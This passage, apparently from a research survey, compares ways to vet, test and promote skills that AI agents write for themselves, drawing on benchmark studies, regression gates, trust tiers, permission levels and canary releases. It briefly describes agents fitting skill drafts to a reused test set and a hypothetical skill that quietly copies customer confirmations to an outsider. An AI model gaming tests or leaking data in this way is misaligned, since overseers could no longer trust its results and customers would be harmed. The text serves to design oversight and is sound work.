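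*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting an agent improve a skill through repeated trials. The agent studied failed runs, wrote up to four new versions, tested them and sent each to a separate reviewing agent. With GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks, the resulting skills gave a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills. When the same model wrote its skills before the task, its pass rate was 42.9%, below the 45.5% it reached with no skills.

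The table shows the three comparisons. The figures for Lei and colleagues are averages over their ten models on the final tasks.

| Source and model | What the agent's skill was based on | No skill | Agent-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | The task, before any attempt | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | The task, before any attempt | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
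| Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The task, before any attempt | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| Lei and colleagues, ten models | A description, before any attempt | 34.7% | 32.1% | 32.2% (never revised) |
| Lei and colleagues, ten models | Every learning attempt, with feedback | 34.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% (revised the same way) |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | The task, before any attempt | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |
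| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | Repeated trials and revisions | 45.5% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

The figures are comparable only within a row. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that even SkillsBench scores may not be comparable across papers, because some of the benchmark's tasks have been replaced and others rewritten.

SkillsBench is good evidence against sharing skills that an agent wrote before trying the task. But an agent that can test and revise its work can match human curators, at least where a program can check the answers. Finance was an exception in Tao and colleagues' results. Human-curated skills scored 37.8% and the agent's scored 26.7%, slightly below the score with no skill. Nine finance tasks are weak evidence at most, but a refund procedure is closer to them than to the mathematics and media tasks where the agent did best.

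### Speed and local knowledge

The usual objection to vetting by a central team is that it is slow. Anthropic's course lesson lists slower spread as the drawback. Until the team gets to the refund skill, every other support worker in Dublin repeats the same search.

A central team may also lack the knowledge that made the skill useful. The O'Reilly article argues that a skill's value lies in the exceptions a team handles in its own way, because the model can already manage the general procedure. The Dublin agent learned about the credit note by hitting an error, and a team working only from the written refund policy might never discover that error.

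Rewriting can lose such details. Lei and colleagues also gave agents summaries of earlier attempts instead of a skill. These agents succeeded on an average of 37.6% of the final tasks, a higher rate than with any kind of skill tested. Lei and colleagues attribute this to skills leaving out details from the original record that later tasks need. Models wrote the skills in that study, but a central team that tidies up someone else's draft could lose details in the same way. Such a team would do well to keep the original record and show the new version to the person who did the work.

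Companies with good access to AI tools don't seem to rely on central authorship alone. At the software company Fin, a dedicated team created a private marketplace of skills that hundreds of engineers use, and their copies update automatically. But Fin's *Claude Code* also describes colleagues benefiting immediately when someone builds a good skill. At Anthropic, engineers put new skills in a trial folder and tell colleagues about them on Slack, according to vionwinnie's summary in *Lessons from Building Claude Code*. Skills that catch on move to the marketplace after some curation. Most of the best skills started as a few lines and a single warning, and grew as Claude ran into new cases.

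To work this way, a central team first has to find the local skills. ChatGPT's admin page shows each skill's owner, its number of users and how often it ran in the past 30 days. Claude's inventory also lists skills that members have made, but it doesn't show their contents, so the team would have to ask the Dublin worker for the file.

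## The case for letting test results decide

Supporters of testing doubt that anyone, whether a department head or a central team, can tell from reading a skill how it will affect other tasks. The effect depends on the model, the other skills in the library and requests the reader hasn't thought of. Supporters would run the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill, and admit it only if results improve and tasks that succeeded without it still succeed.

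Carefully selected skills still need testing. The curated skills in SkillsBench made agents do worse on some tasks. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) cites a software benchmark on which 92 of 98 skills had no statistically significant effect.

To test the refund skill, the retailer could replay past refund requests from Europe and America in a copy of its accounting system. An Ohio refund that worked before but failed with the skill would expose the VAT step even if no accountant had read it, provided someone had thought to include Ohio in the test.

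### How GRASP accepts or refuses a change

Moll and colleagues built GRASP for agents that work in medical records. It starts with an empty library and gives the agent training tasks in batches of 48. After each batch, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model labels each failure by its cause. "Omitted a date filter" is a useful label because it suggests a correction, while "wrong answer" does not.
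2. The model proposes up to four changes, each of which adds, modifies or removes one skill. The library can hold at most ten.
3. The program draws up to 36 tasks from earlier batches. The agent failed half of them when it first tried them and passed the other half. Moll and colleagues call this set the probe.
4. The agent attempts the probe with the current library, then again with each proposed change.

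The first of these runs gives a fresh baseline. The old results can't serve as one, because the library may have changed since then and an agent can pass a task one day and fail it the next. The baseline consists of two counts. F0 is the number of previously failing tasks that now pass, and R0 is the number of previously passing tasks that now fail. F(c) and R(c) are the same counts with candidate c in place. GRASP accepts a candidate only if it meets both conditions:

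- (F(c) − F0) − (R(c) − R0) > 0
- R(c) ≤ R0

A candidate must meet two conditions. It must add more fixes than regressions, and it can't cause more regressions than the current library, however many tasks it fixes.

Suppose the current library fixes three of the failing tasks and fails two of the passing ones, so F0 = 3 and R0 = 2.

| | Fixes | Regressions | Net gain | Within the cap? | Decision |
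|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 2 | (9 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 6 | Yes | Accept |
| Candidate B | 12 | 4 | (12 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 7 | No | Refuse |

Candidate B has the larger net gain, but GRASP rejects it because two more tasks that used to work would fail. If B were the refund skill, Dublin would gain nine refunds and Ohio would lose two.

If several candidates meet both conditions, GRASP takes the one with the highest score. If the winner has regressions, as A does, GRASP also lets the model write a narrower version. It uses that version only if it scores higher and stays within the cap.

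The cap is incomplete because it limits only the number of regressions, not which tasks regress. Candidate A could fix both tasks that fail under the current library and break two others, and its regression count would still be two.

### What GRASP gained

The main benchmark, MedAgentBench, has agents look up patients, reconcile medication orders and submit new entries in a simulated records system, where a program checks each result. GRASP trained on eight of the benchmark's ten task types. Moll and colleagues then tested the finished library on new tasks of those eight types and on the two types left out of training.

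| Model | Familiar types, no skills | Familiar types, GRASP | Unfamiliar types, no skills | Unfamiliar types, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6% | 88.8% | 8.7% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2% | 71.4% | 18.1% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | 84.9% | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | 85.4% | 1.7% | 80.6% |

These are large gains, and GRASP beat all five rival methods with every model. Results on a second version of the benchmark were mixed. Accuracy on familiar types rose from 61.1% to 76.9% with gpt-oss-120b but did not improve with GPT-4.1. On that version's unfamiliar types, DeepSeek's average fell from 83.6% without skills to 67.0% with GRASP, although its runs varied widely. The cap on regressions protects only the kinds of task in the probe.

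Outside medicine, GRASP raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 23.3% to 51.7% on household tasks in a text game and from 20.7% to 41.3% on online shopping. The model gained 5.0 points on database queries but only 0.9 points, which is within the noise, on open-ended work in an operating system. Moll and colleagues conclude that the method works where tasks recur and a program can verify the outcome, a description that fits refunds fairly well.

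Moll and colleagues removed parts of GRASP one at a time to find out which ones mattered, running each variant three times with gpt-oss-120b.

| Variant | Accuracy on familiar types |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 88.8% |
| No grouping of failures by cause | 84.4% |
| No cap on regressions | 81.8% |
| Probe contains only previously failing tasks | 80.2% |
| Model can add skills but not modify or remove them | 80.2% |
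| Probe runs, but the model picks a change without seeing the scores | 70.8% |
| Probe runs, but the program picks a change at random | 67.2% |
| No gate, up to four changes per batch | 63.5% |
| No gate, one change per batch | 40.1% |

Without a gate, adding one change at a time left the agent performing about as well as it had with no skills. The two variants that ran the probe but ignored its scores used as much computing as GRASP, so GRASP's advantage came from using the results, not from the extra computing. The evidence for the cap is weaker. Removing it lowered performance by seven points, but three runs are too few to measure a difference of that size precisely.

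Testing accounts for most of the calls to the language model. Each batch took 534 calls, and 411 of them went to the probe, which ran 36 tasks on each library it tested, with an average of 4.68 libraries per batch and 2.44 calls per task. A simple method that saves a note after each failure took 145 calls per batch. GRASP offsets some of this extra computation later, because its finished library averaged five skills and 5,600 tokens (the units of text a model reads), while most rival methods gave the agent at least 34,000.

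### The same gate on other methods

The gains could have come from testing alone, in which case any method for learning from experience would benefit from it. Moll and colleagues checked this by adding GRASP's gate to all five rival methods. Two of them keep correction notes, ExpeL keeps a list of rules, SkillX extracts skills from successful runs, and Evo-MedAgent stores past cases and lessons. They ran each method without the gate, with the gate and one proposal at a time, and with the gate and four proposals to choose from.

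| Method | Familiar: no gate / one / four | Unfamiliar: no gate / one / four |
|---|---|---|
| Notes after each task | 41.2% / 45.6% / 49.2% | 16.7% / 17.3% / 15.0% |
| Notes after each batch | 34.4% / 49.4% / 62.2% | 13.0% / 13.7% / 22.0% |
| ExpeL | 49.1% / 52.2% / 55.9% | 12.0% / 12.0% / 13.3% |
| SkillX | 53.1% / 57.5% / 55.9% | 21.3% / 20.0% / 19.3% |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8% / 69.4% / 55.7% | 31.3% / 30.7% / 26.1% |
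| GRASP | 40.1% / 73.4% / 88.8% | 27.2% / 50.9% / 56.3% |

With one proposal at a time, the gate raised every rival's score on familiar task types by 1.6 to 15.0 points. On unfamiliar types, it lowered their scores by an average of 0.1 points, while GRASP gained 23.7. Extra testing didn't close the gap. Evo-MedAgent updates after every task, so with four proposals it made 21,060 probe calls per batch, about 51 times as many as GRASP.

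Moll and colleagues think the gate needs a small library in which the agent can rewrite and delete skills as well as add them. If they are right, a company that tests every new skill but never prunes its library may improve only on the tasks it tests. Their reading is plausible, but the experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, so other groups still need to check it.

### Separate tests for help, harm and triggering

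FinSkillOps answers questions about the financial filings that American companies make to their regulator. Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, describe a promotion rule with three parts:

- The skill must raise the share of correct answers on its target cases, which are questions with the kind of error it is supposed to fix.
- Every answer that was correct on a protected suite must stay correct.
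- The skill must never activate on a set of questions outside its scope.

This rule closes the gap in GRASP's cap because it counts a broken protected answer as a regression even if another is repaired. It also tests triggering directly. For the refund skill, the target cases would be double charges in Europe, the protected suite would include American refunds, and the out-of-scope set would include customers who are disputing a charge through their bank. A skill that starts when a customer "asks for money back" should fail the out-of-scope test even if its steps are perfect.

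Over twelve rounds, the system proposed 33 skills and promoted six. Five candidates failed on the protected suite of 120 questions, with seven regressions between them. One limited the agent to a single row of a table, which stopped it from adding up rows when a question required it. Another broke questions into steps, which helped on its target cases but also split up simple questions and misdirected the search for evidence. Both sound like good advice, and a reviewer could easily have approved them.

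On 200 other questions, the share of answers that weren't fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5%. Ma and colleagues also changed how the system diagnosed errors and chose skills during those rounds, so the drop isn't due to the promoted skills alone. In a separate comparison, removing the protected suite let in three regressions and lowered the average score by 0.23 on a five-point scale, though candidates gained more on their own target cases without it. On two public benchmarks, the effect of removing the suite was small enough to be due to chance.

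### Promotion with no person involved

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes people from the process entirely. It collects records from many users' agents during the day and drafts changes to a shared skill library at night. It then picks relevant tasks from that day's records and runs the old and new versions of the skill on them in idle users' environments. A language model compares the outcomes. If it judges the new version better, every user's agent has that version the next morning.

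In SkillClaw's six-day simulation with eight users, scores rose in all four reported categories of work. The paper argues that the deployed library can't get worse over time, because the system accepts only improvements. That would follow only if the nightly comparison were always right and covered every task a change might affect. SkillClaw tests a skill on tasks relevant to it, so it could miss harm to other tasks.

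The paper's records also cast doubt on the comparison. Five times, the system had no new skill to judge in a category, so it retested the existing library overnight. It recorded three of these retests as "reject" and two as "accept", because the same library happened to score higher on those two nights.

Search and retrieval rose from 30.00% to 34.55% after one of those two nights, and safety and alignment rose from 24% to 32% after the other, accounting for that category's entire reported gain. New skills can't explain either increase. Chance is the most likely explanation, and a chance increase could just as easily lead the system to send a useless or harmful change to everyone.

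A promotion rule also depends on the quality of the evidence it receives. *COGNILIFE* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on a marketplace where people publish expert agents, and it gives a sensible rule for updating an agent's skills. The promotion service requires scores from before and after the change, and the second can't be lower. But the program that evaluates skills records only the second score, so it can't supply both, and it doesn't start a promotion by itself.

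Tan and colleagues say that this path is incomplete. An earlier filter compares versions on quality and efficiency, but it mostly uses a model's estimates instead of measured results. A company that buys a product with "tested" skills should ask to see both scores for a few of them.

### How noisy a 36-task test is

GRASP's worked example can show how often luck gets a skill through. Suppose chance alone produced the baseline. Each of the 18 failing tasks then has a 3-in-18 chance of passing on any run, and each of the 18 passing tasks has a 2-in-18 chance of failing. Now test a candidate that has no effect at all. It can meet both of GRASP's conditions in three ways:

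| Regressions | Chance of this | Fixes needed | Chance of that many | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 2 or more | 82.7% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 27.0% | 3 or more | 59.7% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 4 or more | 35.2% | 10.1% |

A useless candidate passes about 36% of the time. If the model proposes four, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.64⁴, or about 83%.

GRASP's real error rate is probably lower, since its agents ran at the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. Moll and colleagues also argue that the gate had more evidence than it needed, because the typical accepted change scored three tasks above the threshold and doubling the probe to 72 tasks didn't improve accuracy. Under the assumptions above, though, a useless candidate would score three or more about 11% of the time. The final accuracy on unseen tasks is better evidence that GRASP works than the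 margin on any single decision.

A stricter test compares results task by task. Suppose candidate A keeps the baseline's three fixes, adds six more and changes nothing else. Six changes in its favor and none against would happen by chance once in 64 tries. If its nine fixes were instead all on other tasks and the baseline's three failed again, it would have nine changes in its favor and three against. A result at least that favorable would happen by chance about 7% of the time. GRASP gives both versions a score of 6. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a gate that keeps a skill edit only if the task-by-task comparison is unlikely to be noise.

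Stricter tests need more tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate from SkillsBench results that certifying a typical helpful skill would take 56 paired tasks, or 135 if the library also limits the share of useless skills among everything it admits. SkillsBench has only 18 paired results per skill, so the stricter library-wide method would admit an average of 2.4 of the benchmark's 87 curated skills, even though many of the others help.

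Repeating each task also helps. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes testing a change that an agent had made to itself. When each task had eight randomized runs, almost all the variation between tasks was noise. A new test with 48 runs per task showed that the change had raised the success rate from 41.6% to 45.2%.

Noise can also keep good skills out. FinSkillOps refuses a candidate if even one of its 120 protected answers gets worse. If each answer had a 1% chance of randomly changing from right to wrong, a harmless skill would pass only 30% of the time (0.99¹²⁰). A company with a rule this strict should rerun a failed task before rejecting the skill.

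Testing on more tasks doesn't correct for an outdated baseline. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a useless skill whose baseline, the results without the skill, was recorded before the model improved. Every decision rule they tried, including the strict ones, admitted the skill at least 65% of the time, because the model's improvement looked like a benefit of the skill. GRASP avoids this error by running the current library again for each decision.

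### Using the same test repeatedly

An author who can keep resubmitting a useless skill will eventually get it through by chance. In the same simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed a sound test 42.4% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence at each new attempt cut this to 2.4%. *PACE* (2026) makes the same criticism of agents that keep any change raising their score on a small test set. It adds that a larger set only postpones the problem, because the number of comparisons keeps growing.

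Agents that revise their own skills add another difficulty, because each new draft can respond to the last result. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of false promotions. Picking the best of several candidates favors those that scored well by luck, testing over many rounds gives a skill more chances to pass by luck, and an agent that learns from the scores can fit its drafts to the test set. Ordinary statistical corrections handle the first two but not the third.

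With their remedy, REUSE, the writer learns only whether a candidate won, not its score or which tasks it failed. REUSE also requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. In the experiment, a language model revised a program that classified types of forest cover, over 200 rounds with up to eight candidates in each. Up to 20.7% of promotions under existing methods brought no real improvement, while REUSE made no false promotions.

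The method that took the highest score each time ended up as accurate as REUSE. With the smaller test set, it made 75 false promotions over 30 runs, but its final improvement was 7.04 points, against 7.02 for REUSE. False promotions did little lasting damage there, perhaps because later versions could replace earlier ones. But skills admitted to a library stay there, and useless ones make the good ones harder for an agent to find.

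Keeping results from the writer also has a drawback. GRASP's writer, for example, needs details of failures to propose a correction. Because that writer sees the expected answers to training tasks, Moll and colleagues searched all 106 finished libraries for answers to the final test tasks. They found none in the skills' rules, apart from a few general constants such as a unit conversion. GRASP also did as well on the final test tasks as on the tasks used to choose its best library, so it doesn't seem to have overfitted to the latter much. Sun and colleagues cite several studies in which reusing a benchmark did less harm than theory predicts.

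A company could instead use new tasks for every test. Chettupalli and Dingari's procedure records a fingerprint of the skill before generating the tasks, so the skill's author can't write it to fit them. They tried the procedure with two models on tasks that a program could generate and check. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it admitted two skills they had written to be helpful, one after 28 tasks and the other after 52. Each study cost less than $10, so price is hardly an objection to testing skills for this kind of work.

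### Work that a program can't check

Many skills have no such generator, and no program that can check whether the agent succeeded. The accounting system can confirm that a refund went through, but it can't determine whether the agent's apology would calm an angry customer or whether a market summary left out the point that mattered.

A language model can act as the judge, as in FinSkillOps. Two people checked 150 of its verdicts. When the choice was between correct and not correct, one agreed with the model on about 91% and the other on about 92%, and they agreed with each other on 93%. That is encouraging, but both people belonged to the research team and neither was a financial expert. The judge also had a reference answer for each question, which a company rarely has for an ordinary task.

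Ma and colleagues planned for an expert to review high-risk or unclear candidates. They had no expert available, so the system passed those candidates through that step by default, and only the automatic checks decided. A company that adds human review for cases its tests can't settle should refuse candidates by default when no reviewer is available.

A skill can also pass every test and still be unsafe. If the refund draft sends a copy of each confirmation to an outsider, the refunds still succeed, so a test of refunds passes. That test would also miss the customer's account number in the text. Tests can catch such problems only if someone thinks to check for them.

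Some tests are hard to run. Testing five libraries on 36 tasks takes 180 attempts, and the retailer can't issue 180 real refunds to evaluate one batch of proposals. It would need a realistic copy of its payment system, like the simulated records system in MedAgentBench. Without one, most of the evidence about a skill has to come from people using it on real work.

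## The case for early admission on probation

Supporters of probation think real work is the best test of a skill. No test set for a refund skill, for example, covers every kind of refund customers will ask for. Supporters would therefore let agents use a new skill early and judge it by its record. During probation, the skill ranks lower in searches, people watch it more closely, or it can do less without approval.

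Early admission helps most with rare procedures. Chalef and colleagues point out that the first verified success may be the only evidence about a procedure for a long time. If the Dublin office saw a double charge twice a year, a rule requiring five examples would keep the refund skill out of use for two years. But probation works best when any harm would be small or easy to reverse, since removing a skill later may not undo the harm it has done.

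### How Zep admits a skill

Zep's service is the most fully described example. Each library belongs to one deployed agent, and by default the service admits every candidate skill that passes its automatic checks. Chalef and colleagues chose this default so that what an agent learns on one run can help on the next. The checks cover evidence that the original task succeeded, limits on when the skill applies, conflicts with other skills, and any tests the company requires.

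Zep doesn't run candidates itself, because it would need a sandbox and login credentials for every customer's tools. A company can run its own tests and send Zep the results. If a candidate fails a test, it is rejected along with any related changes.

A candidate needs a person's approval if it fails one of the other checks, or if two verifiers disagree about whether the original task succeeded. A company can also allow automatic approval for some kinds of task and require a person for the rest. A person's approval has to come from someone who is logged in, so a program with an access key can't give it. Sharing between libraries still requires a person, so automatic approval covers only one agent's library. But if that agent serves a whole support department, a bad skill can affect everyone in it.

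Every admitted version of a skill has one of three trust tiers:

| Tier | Condition |
|---|---|
| Provisional | One successful task supports the skill |
| Corroborated | Two or more separate tasks support it |
| Established | Its record in later use meets a set threshold |

A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one task, so the Dublin agent couldn't corroborate its own skill by retrying the same refund.

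### The two scores

Zep counts a use of a skill as a trial only if the task's success or failure is independently confirmed. Abandoned tasks, unknown outcomes and the agent's own reports don't count. The service calculates two scores from the trials.

The first score, the trust value, determines when a skill becomes established. It is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a limited number of trials. For s successes in t trials, with p = s/t and z = 1.96, the formula is:

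trust value = [p + z²/2t − z√(p(1 − p)/t + z²/4t²)] ÷ (1 + z²/t)

If every trial succeeded, p is 1 and the formula reduces to t/(t + 3.84). A skill with no failures needs 16 verified successes to reach a threshold of 0.8 and 35 to reach 0.9. One failure in 30 trials gives about 0.83. With one failure, a skill needs 53 trials to reach 0.9.

The second score, the search weight, affects how high the skill appears in search results. It starts from n, the number of separate tasks that support the skill, and changes with every trial:

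search weight = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) ÷ (k + t)

The constant k sets how many trials the starting value counts as. The table shows both scores for a skill based on one task, using k = 4 as an example.

| Verified trials | Search weight | Trust value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | No record yet |
| 3 failures | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 successes | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 16 successes | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 29 successes, 1 failure | 0.91 | 0.83 |
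| 35 successes | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Zep multiplies the search weight by a score for how well the skill's description matches the task. A poor record can therefore push a skill below other skills but doesn't hide it. If the refund skill is the only one that matches a double charge, it will come first however often it has failed.

A low rank can also stop a new skill from building a record, because agents are likely to choose the skills above it. Zep's maintenance job can then retire a provisional skill for lack of use. This is a problem for rare procedures, which are the main reason to admit skills on little evidence. A company with many rare procedures should wait a long time before retiring unused skills.

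*From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a simpler design. A new skill starts on probation and becomes active once it has had enough uses and its score, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), exceeds a threshold. The system archives a skill after repeated failures or if a user rejects it. The score estimates the success rate rather than a cautious lower limit on it, so four straight successes are enough to exceed 0.8 and nine to exceed 0.9. The required number of uses therefore matters much more than it does with Zep's trust value.

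### What Zep's benchmarks tested

Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt the tasks in three benchmarks. The service wrote skills from the model's verified successes and admitted them automatically. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then tried the same tasks with and without the skills, at different levels of reasoning effort. Skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons.

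| Benchmark | Tasks | Pass rates without skills | Pass rates with skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (bank customer support) | 97 | 13.1% to 46.4% | 21.6% to 52.8% | 5.2 to 15.5 |
| AppWorld (code that operates apps) | 147 | 68.5% to 92.7% | 87.3% to 98.0% | 4.5 to 18.8 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work under written policies) | 625 | 27.7% to 49.9% | 37.9% to 58.3% | 8.4 to 11.4 |

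Most of the gain came on tasks that Opus had solved. In the banking benchmark, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points on tasks that Opus passed in all four attempts, and 0.6 points on tasks it never passed. This is good evidence that a skill helps agents repeat known work, such as another Dublin refund, but much weaker evidence that it helps with new cases, such as an Ohio refund.

A fourth benchmark, ALFWorld, tested household tasks in rooms that the skills' author had never seen. Skills raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the model already had a worked example of the right kind of task, skills raised the rate less, from 74.6% to 82.8%.

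Automatic admission also let in some harmful skills. In each comparison on EnterpriseOps-Gym, agents did better with skills on 73 to 94 tasks and worse on 14 to 32. One AppWorld scenario had two versions, one asking for items "liked and downloaded" and the other for items "liked or downloaded". The service kept only one rule, and two of the agents did worse with the skill. The VAT step is a similar mistake because it applies one region's rule everywhere.

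None of these results shows whether probation works. Chalef and colleagues froze the skills before the cheaper models used them, so failures couldn't change a skill's rank or tier. In the three main benchmarks, the agents also chose from a plain list instead of using Zep's ranked search. A proper test would let the scores keep updating as agents used the skills, and measure how many harmful skills were demoted and how quickly.

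### Faults that a good record can hide

A success record covers only what the verifier checks. If the accounting system confirmed that an Ohio customer received a refund, Zep would count the use as a success even if the agent also filed an unnecessary VAT note. An accountant might find the notes at the end of the quarter, after the skill had recorded dozens of successes and reached the top tier.

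The record also doesn't show what would have happened without the skill. Suppose the agent handled 95% of refunds correctly on its own, and the skill lowers that to 90%. After 90 successes in 100 trials, the skill's trust value is 0.83, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8 while making results worse. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled evaluation can measure a skill's effect. The retailer could run one by withholding the skill from a random half of refunds. But it would need about 430 refunds in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, far more than most trial periods will provide.

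Some builders doubt that elaborate tiers are worth having. *Skilldex* (2026) argues that star ratings and promotion ladders inflate over time until a high rank means little. The registry it describes has two labels, "verified" for Anthropic's official skills and "community" for all others, with no automatic promotion between them.

Popularity scores can mislead. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, had nine vulnerabilities and about 4,000 faked downloads. Zep's tiers are harder to inflate because they depend on verified outcomes, but a skill that agents use only for easy tasks could still reach the top tier without doing much good.

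### Permissions that depend on trust

A lower rank affects how often agents load a skill, but not what the skill can do once loaded. For refunds, a company would probably care more about what the skill can do. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes four verification levels that determine when an agent must stop and ask.

The proposal separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. An action is reversible if the software can restore the earlier state by itself, as with a file edit saved in a buffer. Sending an email, paying someone and deleting a file from another company's server are irreversible. Reversible actions go ahead at every level. Each skill has a manifest that lists the actions it is meant to take.

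| Level | How a skill gets it | Irreversible actions it can take without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | By default | None |
| Declared | A trusted person examines it and vouches that it does only what its manifest lists | Those in the manifest |
| Tested | It also passes a test with agents that try to cause damage | Those in the manifest, but the session stops if the log and the actual changes don't match |
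| Formal | A program checks a proof that the skill does only what its manifest lists | The same as for a tested skill |

Metere called the formal level aspirational in May 2026. The paper is also inconsistent about actions that a manifest doesn't list. In one passage they are refused outright, and in another a person decides.

Metere justifies levels by arguing that people who must approve every action soon approve without reading. With fewer requests, each should get more attention. While the refund draft was an unverified skill, the agent would need approval for each payment and each email, so a worker could notice the second address on the first confirmation. Once the skill was declared, the agent could pay customers without asking if the manifest included payments.

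A person or an authorized testing program sets a skill's level before the agent starts work, and nothing can raise it during a session. Metere's scheme provides limits that a probation period could use, but it has no rule for giving a skill more freedom after a good record.

In 27,000 simulated runs, the check behind the tested level raised no false alarms and caught every fault that Metere introduced. But it compares only an action's type and target, not its content. It would pass an agent that filed a VAT note on the order it was supposed to work on, even though the order was American.

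Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose levels closer to a probation period. In "shadow", the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. In "assist", a person approves each draft. In "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and in "full", it acts freely and people audit the results later. The same sales agent could assess new customers with full freedom but only draft contract negotiations. Some actions, such as refunds above a certain amount, would need approval at any level. This is a position paper, and Larsen and Moghaddam have not tested the design.

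### Promotion and demotion

Most of these designs make trust harder to gain than to lose. Larsen and Moghaddam let only a person raise a skill's level, while a simple program can lower it after a severe regression. Agents can't edit the level. Jiang and colleagues would let a skill act without supervision after it had behaved reliably over multiple supervised uses, and would demote it after one safety violation.

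Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn this into a numerical rule. They divide an agent's outputs for each skill into equal batches and record how often a person had to correct them. The skill moves up a level if it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The rate is also below a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs pass a quality score, if the company has a reliable way to score them.
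- A person authorizes the promotion.

Demotion needs no authorization. The system lowers the skill's level if the correction rate rises too far or if new requests look too different from earlier ones.

As written, this rule would never promote a skill that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate couldn't fall. A company that adopted the rule should also promote skills whose rate stays near zero.

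A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks. For the refund skill, a supervisor could slip a wrong amount into a draft and see whether the reviewer catches it. Their experiment, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, measured output quality and did not test the promotion rule.

Demotion after one failure is sensible for serious violations but too strict for ordinary errors. A skill with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a one-failure rule would demote most such skills within 100 uses. Weber and Taneja avoid this by using the rate of corrections over a batch. The retailer could combine the two rules, demoting the refund skill at once if it paid a customer twice and using a rate for badly worded emails.

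### Canary releases

Software companies often give a change to a small share of users first and stop if results worsen, which they call a canary release. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, applies this to changes that agents make to themselves. A change goes through four states:

1. Candidate: the agent has proposed a change, and nobody can alter it from this point.
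2. Audit-passed: it has passed tests on new data, along with mandatory checks such as limits on tool permissions.
3. Canary: it runs with limits on how much it can do or how many people it can affect.
4. Committed: it has met the criteria set for the canary period and becomes permanent.

This puts testing before probation, whereas Zep can admit a skill without running it. The canary's limits might cover the share of requests, the people affected, the tools available, the number of tool calls or the budget. Lonkar thinks that sending an agent only a share of the requests may be enough if it just summarizes documents. An agent that changes records may need to work in shadow mode or get approval for each action. The refund skill changes records, so the agent could begin by drafting refunds for a worker to compare with the correct ones.

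Lonkar wants the company to decide in advance what would end the canary and who has the authority to end it. The skill must also stay the same throughout, because if the agent improved it halfway, the results would come from a version that had never passed the tests. Restoring the previous version brings back the old instructions but doesn't recover a payment or unsend an email, so the company needs a separate plan for those.

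Checking results too often causes the same problem as resubmitting a skill until it passes, so Lonkar warns against repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval. Zep's trust value could have this problem too if the service recalculates it after every trial. A skill with a true success rate of 80% has about a 3% chance of starting with 16 successes, enough to pass a threshold of 0.8, and if it fails early, it can still pass later.

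Lonkar has not tried the sequence on a real agent. The paper reports a simulation of the audit stage with 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed changes, each equally likely to be helpful or harmful. When the automatic judge was far too generous, a gate that relied on it accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns. Lonkar's gate, which first compares the judge with a more trusted evaluation, accepted none.

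This protection required a lot of data. With 5,000 test results and 5,000 comparisons between judges for each change and each measure, the gate accepted only 53% to 76% of helpful changes. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. The retailer won't have thousands of new test cases for every draft skill, so it would have to accept weaker guarantees at the audit stage, and more faults would reach the canary.

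### Quarantine periods

Quarantine keeps a skill out of use for a set time. Debian, a widely used Linux operating system, has long used a waiting period for software packages. A new version first goes into a collection called "unstable". Once it meets Debian's conditions, it moves to "testing", which more cautious users install.

Debian's *Bug#540852* (2018) quotes guidance that sets a wait of 10 days for ordinary changes, 5 days for problems serious enough to hold up a release, and 2 days for security fixes. The project later made the wait depend on test results. From May 2018, a package whose tests showed no regressions waited three days less, which reduced the default to two days, while a regression added ten days, according to Debian's *autopkgtest results influencing migration from unstable to testing* (2018). A mailing-list reply from Debian (2023) confirms that by February 2023, a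 package that had waited five days still couldn't move while a test was pending. In a Debian discussion that December, one participant wrote that the urgency setting no longer mattered much in practice.

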